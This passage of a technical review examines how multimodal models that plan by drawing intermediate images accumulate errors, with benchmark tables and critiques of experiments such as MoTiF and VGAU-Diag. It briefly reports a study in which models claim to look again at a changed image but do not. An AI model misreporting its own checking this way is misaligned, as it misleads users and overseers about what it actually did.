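| MiniBehavior (9×9) | 75.8 | 0.4 | 83.8 | 14.7 |

Larger boards need longer plans, so these results could look like drift. But the fall is too steep for length alone. On 6×6 FrozenLake boards, the largest in training, exact match was still 82.4%. If each step were equally likely to succeed on 7×7 boards, the plans would have to be about eight times as long to bring the score down to 20.4%:

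$$\frac{\ln 0.204}{\ln 0.824}\approx 8.2$$

One extra row and column cannot lengthen the average route that much, so single steps must have become less reliable, probably because the layout and cell size were new to the model. A 7×7 board also leaves only about five image codes per cell, compared with seven on a 6×6 board.

The point at which runs failed supports this. A run that achieves exact match has a progress rate of 1, so the average progress of the failed runs is

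$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}-\mathrm{EM}}{1-\mathrm{EM}}$$

On the larger boards, failed runs completed an average of about 14% of the plan before the first mistake in FrozenLake and MiniBehavior, and 13% in Maze. If the first mistake in a five-move plan were equally likely at every move, the average would be 40%. Most failed runs therefore went wrong near the start, when few errors could have built up.

Failures also came early on familiar boards. Average progress before the first mistake was 19% for FrozenLake, 12% for Maze and 33% for MiniBehavior. Wasteful moves counted as mistakes, and the opening moves may be the hardest to choose because the goal is furthest away. Drawing may therefore still have become less accurate later, but such a decline cannot explain most of the failures.

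Longer plans are also harder for models that don't generate images. In the Sokoban tests in *Lost in the Grid*, GPT-6.1 wrote the whole plan at once. Its success rate fell from 78.7% on one-box levels to 45.3% on three-box levels when it received the board as an image, and from 77.3% to 53.3% when it received the board as text. A lower score on long puzzles is therefore not evidence of drift unless someone also checks the intermediate images.

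### A planner that does not redraw the board

In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (September 2026), Xiao, Zhao and colleagues argued that pixel errors accumulate because image-based planners redraw a mostly unchanged scene at every step. Their system reads the start image once. After each move, it updates a compact internal vector that represents the current situation, without generating an image.

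On the *Visual Planning* test puzzles, this system had exact-match scores of 99.5% on FrozenLake, 96.3% on Maze and 83.9% on MiniBehavior, about 8 to 22 points above the best image-only model. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from drift, because the two systems also use different base models and training targets.

Xiao and colleagues also do not measure drift in the image-only models. They show examples of duplicated and vanished objects and repeat the exact-match and progress scores that Xu and colleagues published. These scores do not measure whether the images became less accurate from step to step.

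They checked their own system by using a simple linear formula to read the agent's displacement from the internal vector in 2,240 intermediate states, taken from plans of 7 to 14 moves. The reading was exactly right in more than 99.3% of cases on each puzzle. However, the moves came from correct reference plans, so this test resembles training more than use.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of plan length from that of board size. They trained a version of the system on histories of at most five moves and tested it on 166 mazes that needed six to eight. Exact match was 78.3%, compared with 86.7% for a version trained on the full range of histories. Exceeding the plan length seen in training therefore lowered the score, but far less than larger boards did for the image-only model. Repeating the experiment with a model that generates images would show how much of its decline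 comes from the number of images.

### Compounding errors in *MentisOculi*

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MentisOculi*, report that drawing errors compound quickly in general-purpose unified multimodal models. Their benchmark has five kinds of puzzle:

- Form Board: choose the pieces that fill a given outline.
- Hinge Folding: rotate a chain of hinged shapes to match a target.
- Paper Fold: work out where the holes are after a folded, punched sheet is opened.
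- Rush Hour: move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park.
- Sliding Puzzle: restore a scrambled photograph by moving the empty tile.

Each puzzle has five levels, set by the minimum number of steps in a solution, with 30 examples per level. Most tasks don't use simple grid positions, so that a short list of coordinates cannot replace the picture. In Rush Hour, for instance, cars can be anywhere in the car park and at an angle.

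On easy Rush Hour levels, the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image often followed the true states closely. On harder levels, the model added exits, added or removed cars, and moved cars in forbidden directions, and these mistakes accumulated over the steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had trouble keeping objects consistent in every task, and its pictures drifted into impossible arrangements instead of returning to valid ones.

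Zeller and colleagues drew these conclusions from inspecting random samples and give no error rate for each step, so it is unclear whether later pictures are worse because earlier ones were wrong. A hard Rush Hour puzzle may also have more blocking cars, which would make even its first picture harder to draw.

The samples cover only runs in which a model produced usable pictures. Gemini 3 Pro Image failed to produce them in 27.2% of cases overall, and in 50% to 80% of cases on Hinge Folding, after up to nine attempts per puzzle. The third model, Emu 3.5, failed in 28.9% of cases after up to 15 attempts.

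The final scores don't show whether errors build up over successive images. All the models performed at or below chance on Level 5, but Zeller and colleagues attribute the below-chance results mainly to models stopping early and using too few moves. They also trained a language model to solve Rush Hour by reasoning in text alone, without generating images. It solved all 30 puzzles on Level 1 but only 5 of 30 on Level 5.

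Giving the image-generating models true images of the intermediate states helped the two Gemini models greatly on Form Board. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, it only brought them up to the level of the versions that answered in text. On the two planning puzzles, Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, it brought little or no improvement, and supplying the images one at a time made little difference, so the wrong images were not the only obstacle.

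### A measured decline over ten steps

*Imagine to Act* (2026) reports measurements at successive steps for generated computer screens. Its model predicts how an app's screen will look after each action, in order to create training data for AI agents. The model's quality score fell from 70.71 after one step to 48.84 after ten. Screens contain far more text and detail than a grid puzzle, so the rate of decline may not apply to puzzles, but one would expect some decline when a model continues from its own pictures.

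The system uses another AI model to filter out poor screens. In a set of 1,599 imagined sequences, the paper attributes the loss of sequences to accumulated degradation, not to a sharp drop in the share of screens that passed at each step. Even if a steady 95% passed at each step, about 40% of sequences would be gone after ten steps. The filter keeps sequences with degraded screens out of the training data but does not repair them.

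## Pictures that contradict the text and text that ignores the picture

In a maze task from *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, the model wrote a route that began with two steps left, four down and four up. It then drew a blue path that did not follow those moves and ran through walls. After processing the picture, it wrote that the path reached the end "without hitting any walls" and gave a confident wrong answer.

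The model lost information twice in this run, first when it turned text into a picture and again when it turned the picture back into text. Li and colleagues call this modal isolation, meaning that text and pictures still alternate but neither reliably informs the other. A person who trusted the text would have accepted both the faulty picture and the final answer.

### Two losses and how they interact

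The paper's name for the drawing error, the distance from the intended state $\hat w_i$ to the rendered state $w_i^V$, is cross-modal hallucination. It calls the reading error, the distance from the rendered state to the read state $\tilde w_i$, the visual utilization deficit. Adding both over a chain of $K$ pictures gives the modality transition loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MT}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\alpha\,d(\hat w_i,w_i^V)+\beta\,d(w_i^V,\tilde w_i)\Big)$$

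The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of error counts.

Li and colleagues argue that each error makes the other more likely. Suppose the elf in the 3×3 FrozenLake puzzle should move from column 3 to column 2, but the picture shows elves in both column 1 and column 2. When the model writes the next piece of text, it has to interpret an impossible board and may mention only the elf in column 1. If it then writes that this elf should move up, the image generator receives an instruction about one elf and a picture with two, and it may move the wrong one.

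The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. A misreading leads to a wrong instruction, but a picture that follows a wrong instruction exactly has no drawing error. The two losses measure whether the text and pictures agree and compare neither with the true state, so a model that plans to walk into a hole, draws it faithfully and describes it accurately has a total loss of zero.

### Stage one of MoTiF: training on wrong pictures

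To reduce both losses, Li and colleagues developed a training method called MoTiF (Modality Transition Fidelity). They applied it to BAGEL, training a separate model for each of four tasks:

- Sokoban: choose the minimum number of moves from eight options.
- Maze: find the route and count its turns.
- Multi-hop manipulation: follow instructions to add, remove or change objects in a scene, then answer a question about the result.
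- Ball tracking: work out which hole a ball enters after bouncing off walls.

A solver supplied the correct answers and reasoning steps, and a program drew the correct intermediate pictures. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote the steps as natural text. This produced 7,365 to 8,000 correct chains per task.

The researchers then replaced one picture in a chain with a corrupted version. They told Gemini which picture was wrong, gave it the text that originally followed, and asked it to write a new continuation. The continuation describes the error, then either carries on from what the picture should have shown or repeats the drawing instruction so that the model can try again. An AI judge removed continuations that did not deal with the error correctly.

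BAGEL trained on these chains with the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\ln P_\theta(t_i\mid h_i)+\sum_{j\notin\mathcal M}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}(x_j\mid h_j)$$

The first sum trains the model to write each piece of text $t_i$ given everything before it, $h_i$. The second adds up the flow-matching loss for the pictures $x_j$, each conditioned on everything before it, $h_j$. The second sum leaves out the corrupted pictures, which form the set $\mathcal M$, so the model learns to respond to wrong pictures but does not learn to draw them.

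When a model detects an error in a picture and continues from the intended state, its reading error is zero because it described the picture correctly before deliberately ignoring it. In the maze run, by contrast, the model misread the picture and accepted it.

### Stage two: rewarding pictures that match the instruction

The second stage uses Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models. The model receives the start of a correct chain, up to a drawing instruction, and generates 16 candidates for the next picture. The judge compares each candidate with the true image and scores it 1 if the two show the same state and 0 otherwise.

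GRPO trains the model on differences between candidates, so the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong pictures. The method therefore works best on steps that the model already draws correctly some of the time.

Li and colleagues do not reward a correct final answer in either stage, because doing so could reinforce chains that reach the right answer through false intermediate steps. Stage two starts every attempt from correct earlier pictures, so it does not train the model to recover from a series of its own mistakes.

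### Task accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Manipulation | Ball tracking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 16.7 | 10.1 | 45.3 | 29.3 | 25.4 |
| BAGEL after stage one | 43.7 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| BAGEL after stage two | 50.0 | 70.6 | 90.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote the training text | 37.3 | 11.4 | 88.0 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
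| Qwen3.5-27B, the judge | 81.0 | 16.5 | 86.7 | 32.0 | 54.0 |

Most of the improvement came in stage one, which added 41.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 in stage two.

The second gain is also less certain because the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 126 Sokoban puzzles, 79 mazes and 75 puzzles of each of the other kinds. If those sizes are right, stage two added about eight correct answers in Sokoban and two or three in each of the other tasks.

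### What the first gain can be credited to

Li and colleagues argue that training on correct chains teaches a model what to produce but not how to check it. Their results do not test this, because they include no version of BAGEL trained only on correct chains. They compare a model with no training on these puzzles to one that had both puzzle training and practice with wrong pictures.

The size of the training sets suggests that much of stage one was ordinary puzzle training. Each set is exactly twice as large as the set of correct chains (15,994 examples against 7,997 for Sokoban), so the researchers probably kept every correct chain and added one corrupted version of it. Even a corrupted chain has only one wrong picture, and the rest of it still shows how to solve the puzzle. The solver must also have contributed a lot, since Gemini alone solved only 11.4% of the mazes, yet BAGEL reached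 67.1% after learning from text that Gemini had rewritten.

Plain fine-tuning can bring gains of this size. *ThinkMorph* (Gu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained BAGEL on about 24,000 correct chains of text and images, none of which contained a deliberately wrong picture. Of these, 6,000 were for finding a safe path across a grid. Accuracy on the grid task in the VSP benchmark rose from 0.83% to 86.67%.

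That result makes it likely that a good part of MoTiF's first gain came from learning the puzzles, but it does not replace the missing comparison. The grid puzzles were different, and BAGEL's starting score was low partly because it had trouble producing a usable answer. ThinkMorph also scored only 8.9% on MoTiF's mazes, so skill at one kind of grid does not carry over to another.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, report results for each training step separately, using the same base model, BAGEL. Its average score on seven tests of spatial reasoning and perception was 59.5% at first, 62.0% after plain fine-tuning, and 65.2% after reinforcement learning on both text and pictures. Reinforcement learning on the text alone gave 62.1%, hardly better than fine-tuning. This supports the idea behind MoTiF's second stage,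 that training the pictures is worthwhile, although the rewards also included the final answer and the tests were not planning puzzles.

### A controlled test of learning to check

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) ran the kind of comparison that MoTiF lacks, using models that read images but do not draw them. Lyu, Shi and Wang inserted one false sentence about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning. The model could still see the image, and they counted only questions it had answered correctly without the false sentence.

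When given a false sentence about photographs of everyday scenes, ten models returned to the right answer only 50% of the time on average. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they were right 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced the image with a written description, the models overcame the false sentence in 86% of cases. Models that adopted the false claim still directed attention to the object in question, so they were not simply overlooking the image.

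The researchers then trained two of the models in two ways on the same questions. One group of examples began with a false sentence and showed how to correct it from the image, and the control group began with a true sentence. The table shows how often each model recovered from a false sentence on new questions, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Control training | Training on corrections |
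|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |

Training on corrections beat the control by 19 points for one model and 26 for the other, so practice with errors can teach a skill that ordinary examples do not. The training also worked when the false claim began with "Looking at the image", a phrase that made untrained models less likely to correct it. Text in planning chains often begins similarly.

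These results make MoTiF's explanation more plausible, but the two methods teach opposite corrections. Lyu and colleagues trained models to use a correct image to reject false text. In MoTiF's corrupted chains, a wrong picture follows correct text. A model could do well on these chains by always favoring the text when the two disagree, but this rule would fail whenever the text contained the mistake. Giving a MoTiF-trained model a correct picture after a wrong sentence would show whether it had learned this rule or had learned to check which of the two was wrong.

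In *Prism*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the model to judge the complete text and the complete series of pictures separately, without assuming in advance that either is right. If only the text passes, the system redraws the pictures from it, and if only the pictures pass, it rewrites the text. If both fail, training makes the model less likely to produce that text. On BAGEL, this raised a score for following image prompts from 76.5 to 78.3 and a score for understanding images from 65.0 to 69.6. Zhang and colleagues did not test planning puzzles, and a judge copied from the model may miss the same errors as the model.

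A model may also write that it is checking an image without doing so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reports that after an image had changed, models often claimed to look again but kept to their earlier reasoning. One large reasoning model's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. It recovered almost fully when the user explicitly asked the model to look again, so the model could check the image but did not do so unprompted. A sentence such as "I see that the path is clear" is therefore weak evidence that the text depends on the picture.

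### What the rates at each crossing measure

MoTiF's judge also scored single steps. For text to image, it decided whether a new picture showed the right state. For image to text, it decided whether the next piece of text was correct. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed before and after stage two:

| Task | Text to image, before | Text to image, after | Image to text, before | Image to text, after |
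|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 56.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 51.2 |
| Maze | 80.0 | 88.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| Manipulation | 49.3 | 58.7 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| Ball tracking | 73.3 | 76.0 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 64.5 |

Pictures followed the instructions more often after stage two, as intended. The small fall in the other direction is probably within the range of chance. The table starts after stage one, so it does not show whether that stage's practice with wrong pictures reduced the reading error, as it was meant to.

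The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, solved only 16.5% of the mazes when tested on them directly. This matters less for the text-to-image scores, because the judge is given the true image and only has to decide whether the two pictures show the same state. For the image-to-text scores, it has no reference image or answer and must inspect the picture and follow the reasoning, so its verdicts on mazes are less reliable. The same judge also supplied the rewards in stage two, so some of the measured improvement may come from pictures becoming better suited to this judge. For Sokoban and Maze, a program that compares cells could check its verdicts.

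The image-to-text score also measures more than how accurately the model reads the picture. To pass, the text must describe the picture accurately, contain correct reasoning, use the required format and, unless it is the final answer, give a clear instruction for the next picture. A model that reads the picture perfectly but then chooses a bad move fails, so the 64.5% does not directly measure reading error.

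The rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chain needs every crossing to succeed. The paper's example of a successful maze run contains two generated pictures. If the four crossings succeeded independently at the rates in the table, all four would succeed in only a third of such runs:

$$0.88^2\times0.653^2\approx0.33$$

Yet the model answered 70.6% of the mazes correctly. At most about 65% of runs could have been free of failures, even if all the failures fell in the same runs. The test sets are small and the judge makes mistakes, but the model often seems to have reached the right answer after a crossing had failed.

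### When the text does not need the picture

One explanation is that the model can keep track of a simple maze in text alone, without pictures. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) describes plain fine-tuning of BAGEL on all four of MoTiF's task types, with and without generated pictures. The pictures clearly helped with manipulation and ball tracking but did not notably improve results in Maze or Sokoban. In Maze, the best version neither drew pictures nor wrote out coordinates.

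To find out how this version managed, the researchers masked the agent's coordinates in the text and trained small networks to recover them from BAGEL's internal state. On 5×5 mazes, the networks did no better than chance when BAGEL had random weights, but were almost always right once it was fine-tuned. The model was evidently tracking the agent's position internally, so on such mazes its text may be no worse for ignoring a wrong picture.

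The same paper proves a limit on how far errors in a chain can affect the answer. Let $p_A$ be the ideal distribution of answers and $q_A$ the model's distribution. For a chain with $H$ pictures,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A\,\Vert\,q_A)\le\sum_{i=1}^{H+1}e_i^{\text{text}}+\sum_{i=1}^{H}e_i^{\text{image}}$$

The left side measures how far the model's answers are from ideal. On the right, $e_i^{\text{text}}$ and $e_i^{\text{image}}$ are the average errors in predicting each piece of text and each picture. The right side is an upper limit, so the picture errors can be large while the answers stay correct. Removing the pictures removes the second sum, but it may make the first larger if the model then has to track a complicated scene in text.

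Long series of pictures can interfere with the text. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) compares how well a model predicts the same written reasoning with and without its pictures. A few pictures could help, but as their number grew, the model predicted the text equally well or better without them, even though the pictures contained relevant information.

### Correct plans that the picture does not carry out

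Drawing errors are easier to study when a model makes only one picture and does not have to read it afterwards. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models requests that required them to work out what the picture should contain. In one, a farmer plants a 2×2 grid of vegetables, a rabbit eats the orange carrot in the top left corner, and the farmer puts a white radish there. The model reasons in text, summarizes what the picture should show, and then draws it.

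BAGEL's written reasoning was correct in 93.4% of cases, but only 17.8% of its pictures were. So at most about one in five correct plans led to a correct picture. In the garden example, the text correctly replaced the carrot with a radish, but the picture still had an orange carrot in the corner.

Yang and colleagues then varied what BAGEL received when it drew the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures for all requests and for those about spatial arrangements:

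| Text available when drawing | All requests | Spatial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original request only | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Request, reasoning and summary | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| Reasoning and summary | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Reasoning from an unrelated request, and summary | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| Summary repeated eight times | 56.6 | 48.0 |
| Summary only | 62.6 | 58.0 |

The model needed to reason to write a good summary, but it made far better pictures when its context no longer included the reasoning. Length explains little of the difference, since repeating the summary eight times lowered the score by only six points. Reasoning about the right picture hurt the results almost as much as reasoning about a different one.

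This probably happens because words in the reasoning influence the picture even when the text rejects what they describe. In another example, a customer refuses sour cream on a taco. The reasoning correctly leaves it out, but the picture includes it, and the part of the image showing the cream is strongly linked to the word "cream" in the reasoning. All eight models in the study scored 8 to 45 points higher when they drew from the summary alone.

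Even when BAGEL received summaries that people had checked against the correct answer, only 69.6% of its pictures were right. The remaining errors must come mostly from drawing, though a few may be mistakes by the AI judge, which agreed with human raters on about 93% of pictures.

This suggests a risk for planning models that write at length before each picture. MoTiF's training text deliberately includes long reasoning, and in one published maze run the model explores a dead end before it finds the right route. Mentioning the rejected route could make it more likely to appear in the picture. Giving the image generator only the previous picture and the final drawing instruction might help. *UReason* does not test this remedy, because its models draw each scene from scratch, whereas a planning model must also preserve the board from the previous picture.

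## What happens to the answer when the image is wrong

A planning model can draw a wrong picture and still give the right answer, as the MoTiF-trained model often seems to have done in its mazes. There are four common reasons:

- The error may be irrelevant to the question. If the hole in the top left corner of the 3×3 FrozenLake puzzle vanishes from a picture, "left, up" is still the shortest plan.
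- The text may carry the true state, so the model can continue correctly despite the picture.
- The model may guess the right answer option.
- The test may leak information, for instance by revealing how many moves the solution has.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of a model's chains contain only correct pictures, and that 95% of these chains end in a correct answer. In the other 30%, the model guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. Then 7.5% of all chains reach a correct answer despite containing at least one wrong picture.

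| Invented example | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures correct | 66.5% | 3.5% | 70% |
| At least one picture wrong | 7.5% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Total | 74% | 26% | 100% |

About one correct answer in ten (7.5 out of 74) follows a wrong chain. If $c$ is the share of correct chains, $a$ the accuracy after a correct chain and $g$ the accuracy after a wrong one, this proportion is

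$$\frac{(1-c)\,g}{c\,a+(1-c)\,g}$$

The share of correct answers that follow a wrong chain of images grows quickly as the images get worse. If only 30% of the chains were correct and nothing else changed, that share would be 38%.

In the mazes of Uni-MMMU, a still larger share of correct answers came with a wrong image, even though the model had to write out every move instead of choosing from options. The scores of GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's image generator are consistent with 27 correct plans and only one fully correct series of pictures in a test set of 149 mazes. At least 26 of the 27 correct plans would therefore have come with a picture that the checking program rejected.

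Some of those pictures may have been easier for the model to interpret than for the program. Zou and colleagues report that 84% of this system's maze pictures contained at least one cell that the program could not classify as floor, wall, start or goal. Only 15% of the pictures from Google's nano-banana had such a cell, but just 1.8% of its pictures matched the correct maze, and none of its roughly seven correct plans came with a fully correct series of pictures.

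### Replacing the helper image

A maze that is hard to draw may also be hard to solve, so counts like these don't show how a wrong picture affects the answer. A better test keeps the puzzle the same and changes only the picture, as Zhu and colleagues did with their benchmark, VGAU-Diag.

VGAU-Diag contains 100 puzzles of each of six kinds. Besides Maze and Sokoban, they are:

- Path: name the lettered points on the route between two triangles.
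- Onet: clear a board of fruit icons by linking identical pairs with lines that turn at most twice.
- Parking: a grid version of Rush Hour, in which a red car has to reach the exit.
- Klotski: slide blocks around a crowded board until a large block reaches its goal.

A puzzle counts as easy, medium or hard depending on the length of its shortest solution. Easy mazes take one to six moves and hard ones take 18 to 30. The step sizes in the published scores imply that there are only 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard puzzles of each kind.

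In the substitution test, Zhu and colleagues gave easy puzzles to Qwen language models of six sizes, using the generate-then-answer procedure. The correct helper image was the puzzle overlaid with a coordinate grid. The models read images but did not draw the helpers themselves, so the researchers could choose what each model saw: random noise, an image from another puzzle of the same kind, the output of one of three image generators, or the correct helper.

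The table gives the share of easy puzzles that the strongest of these models, Qwen3.6-Plus, solved in the fewest possible moves, in percent:

| Helper image | Maze | Sokoban | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text alone) | 70.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Random noise | 60.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Image from another puzzle | 15.0 | 11.6 | 30.0 |
| Drawn by Qwen-Image | 38.3 | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| Drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit | 58.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
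| Drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| True helper | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With 20 mazes, each one is worth five points, and the standard error of a score of 70% is about ten points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{20}}\approx0.10$$

The drop from 70.0% to 60.0% with noise is a difference of two mazes and could easily be chance. On Parking, the model scored higher with noise than without any helper. When given the image from another maze, the model failed 11 of the 14 mazes it could solve in text, far too many to be chance.

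The pattern is less clear in the smaller Qwen models. Across all six models and three types of puzzle, the image from another puzzle gave a lower score than noise in 11 of 18 comparisons, the same score in three and a higher one in four. Many of the differences were tiny, and the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. But the second-largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 31.6% of the Sokoban puzzles with an image from another puzzle and only 20.0% with noise. The evidence that plausible errors are worse than noise therefore comes mainly from the strongest model and from mazes.

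### Why a plausible error can do more harm than noise

When the image is noise, the model can plan as if it had no intermediate image, because noise shows no walls, player or coordinates that could conflict with the original puzzle. An image of a different maze can mislead the model because it shows a complete maze in the right style. If the model takes its route from that image, the moves are legal there but run into walls in the maze it was supposed to solve.

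Zhu and colleagues describe three stages as the generated image gets closer to the true one. An irrelevant image merely distracts the planner, a plausible but incorrect one misleads it, and an accurate one helps. The planner's accuracy can therefore fall before it rises. For example, it might drop when a developer improves an image generator from meaningless output to convincing but wrong mazes.

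*Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) describes a similar error in a geometry problem. MathCanvas, a model that draws diagrams while it solves mathematics problems, redrew a polygon as an irregular shape that did not close. For 92% of the text tokens after the drawing, the model gave more attention to its own picture than to the original. It then reasoned from an edge that existed only in the drawing and reached a wrong answer. The use of this false edge is stronger evidence that the drawing caused the mistake than the high attention, which would be weak evidence alone. The paper chose this single run as an example of harm, so the run does not indicate how common such errors are.

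A picture can also keep a model from correcting a mistake it has already made. In one test, ThinkMorph, the version of BAGEL trained on chains of text and pictures, had to choose the piece that completes an image. It chose the wrong piece and then drew the image with that piece in place. According to *Visual-OPSD* (2026), the drawing reinforced the wrong choice. In another case, noise in the drawing hid the breaks along the edges that would have shown the piece did not fit.

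Step-by-step drawing carries the same risk, because a neat picture of an illegal move can make the move look legal. A wrong state image may also be harder to disregard than a wrong helper image. In generate-then-answer, the original puzzle stays valid throughout the task, so the model can always return to it. In step-by-step drawing, the start image is out of date after the first move, so a model that disregards the latest picture has to work out the current state from the start image and the list of moves.

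### A test that revealed the number of moves

Zhu and colleagues ran the same substitutions on step-by-step drawing, replacing the picture after each move. Some models did better with noise images than with text alone. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 41.6% of the easy Sokoban puzzles with noise and 30.0% with text alone. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.6% of the Parking puzzles with noise and 5.0% with text alone.

Noise cannot show where the cars are, so the pictures could not explain these gains. The researchers traced the problem to their own test procedure, which looked up the length of the shortest solution and ran exactly that many rounds of one move each. Every answer therefore had the right number of moves unless the model broke a rule first.

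This is a large hint. With four directions and up to six moves, there are 5,460 possible answers to an easy maze:

$$4+4^2+4^3+4^4+4^5+4^6=5460$$

If the test reveals that the solution has two moves, only 16 are left.

The hint may help even more in Parking, where the red car has to slide right, one cell per move, until it reaches the exit. If nothing blocks the car, a model can solve the puzzle by writing "red car, right" in every round, as long as the test stops it at the right moment. Easy Parking puzzles take one to five moves, so some may be this simple, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how many.

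They removed the hint by asking the model after each round how many moves remained and stopping when it answered zero. The table gives the share of easy puzzles solved for some of the models that had seemed to benefit from drawing, in percent:

| Model and puzzle | Text alone | Drawing, number of moves revealed | Drawing, number not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2, Parking | 0.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
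| LLaDA2.0-Uni, Parking | 5.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| BAGEL, Sokoban | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Show-o2, Maze | 5.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| LLaDA2.0-Uni, Maze | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers tested eight open unified multimodal models on six types of puzzle, with and without revealing the number of moves. Of the 48 scores, 20 were above zero when the number was revealed, but only two were when it wasn't, each from a single solved puzzle out of 20.

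Show-o2 and LLaDA2.0-Uni accept only one image at a time, so from the second round on they received their own latest image instead of the original puzzle. Show-o2's 56.6% is therefore less likely to have come from tracking the state of the board.

The new procedure also makes the task harder because the model now has to recognize when it has finished. Show-o2 might have chosen the same moves as before but stopped too early or too late. The fall to zero shows that its earlier score depended on the hint, but not that all its moves were guesses.

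*UniG2U-Bench* may have the same weakness. For its mazes and sliding puzzles, it runs one round of drawing for each step in the solution. BAGEL's maze score rose from 2.1% when it answered directly to 28.1% when it drew every step, and its sliding-puzzle score rose from 0.9% to 19.5%. Zhu and colleagues describe the benchmark's gains as improvements in step-level accuracy, the share of single moves that are correct. If BAGEL's maze scores measure step-level accuracy, a model that picked one of four directions at random in the right number of rounds would score about 25%.

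However, the hint does not always help. In the same test, Ovis-U1's score fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on sliding puzzles when it had to draw.

### When imperfect pictures help

Zou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared GPT-4.1 working without pictures, GPT-4.1 with pictures from OpenAI's image generator, and GPT-4.1 with true images in place of the generated ones. Besides mazes, the tasks were choosing the piece that completes an image (jigsaw), solving a 3×3 sliding puzzle, and solving geometry problems after drawing extra lines in the figure. The results, in percent, were:

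| Task | No pictures | Generated pictures | True images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, whole plan correct | 9.4 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| Maze, single moves correct | 56.1 | 49.0 | 68.1 |
| Sliding puzzle, whole plan correct | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Sliding puzzle, single moves correct | 24.0 | 25.6 | 34.7 |
| Jigsaw | 78.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Geometry | 16.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 |

Only the result for whole maze plans clearly supports the paper's conclusion that even imperfect pictures improve accuracy. The number of solved mazes rose from about 14 to 27 out of 149, a gain of 8.7 percentage points with a standard error of about four. The gain in geometry was one problem out of 140, and the number of complete sliding-puzzle solutions did not change.

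With generated pictures, the model solved more whole mazes but got fewer single moves right. Drawing may have made the runs more extreme, with the model either staying on course and solving the whole maze or following a wrong picture early on and getting most of the remaining moves wrong. Zou and colleagues observed that this system's pictures were consistent with one another but sometimes changed the layout of walls and paths, which misled later planning.

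It is also unclear how much of the gain in whole plans came from what the pictures showed. With pictures, GPT-4.1 chose one move at a time over several rounds. If it wrote the whole plan at once without them, the extra rounds alone may have helped. Running the same rounds with noise instead of pictures, as VGAU-Diag does, would separate the two effects. The hint about length is less of a concern here, because the rounds continued until the model wrote its final list of moves.

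The VGAU-Diag results are consistent with the idea that imperfect images can help. The image that made Qwen3.6-Plus fail so many mazes came from a different puzzle, so most of its layout was wrong, whereas a generated helper image may have only a few wrong cells or labels. Qwen-Image-Edit's helper images raised the same model's Sokoban score from 30.0% to 78.3%, compared with 100% for correct ones, so the model evidently gained a lot from imperfect images.

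Nano Banana 2 also did better with helper images it drew itself than with text alone on all six kinds of easy puzzle. Its score rose from 35% to 55% on Maze and from 35% to 70% on Onet. When it drew every step of a maze instead, its score fell to 10%. Drawing every step requires a correct image after each move, while a single helper image only needs to make the original puzzle easier to read.

### Two measures of fit between picture, reasoning and answer

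Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used its picture. *UniG2U-Bench* therefore adds two scores, which the language model GPT-4o assigns on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Reasoning-to-visual alignment (RA) measures how well the picture carries out the intended reasoning step. It combines how closely the picture follows the drawing instruction, how good it looks and how relevant it is to the task.
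- Answer-to-visual alignment (AL) measures how well the final answer fits both the picture and the original question. It combines the agreement between picture and answer, the agreement between question and answer, and the coherence of the reasoning.

RA is close to the drawing error described earlier, and AL corresponds more loosely to the reading error. As with those two errors, neither score requires the picture to match a true image, so a model can get a high AL and still fail the maze.

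The benchmark's chart questions show how differently models react to poor pictures. In this task, the model redraws or simplifies a chart before it answers a question about it. Accuracy is in percent, based on 100 questions:

| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy after drawing | RA | AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 92.0 | 91.0 | 1.96 | 4.66 |
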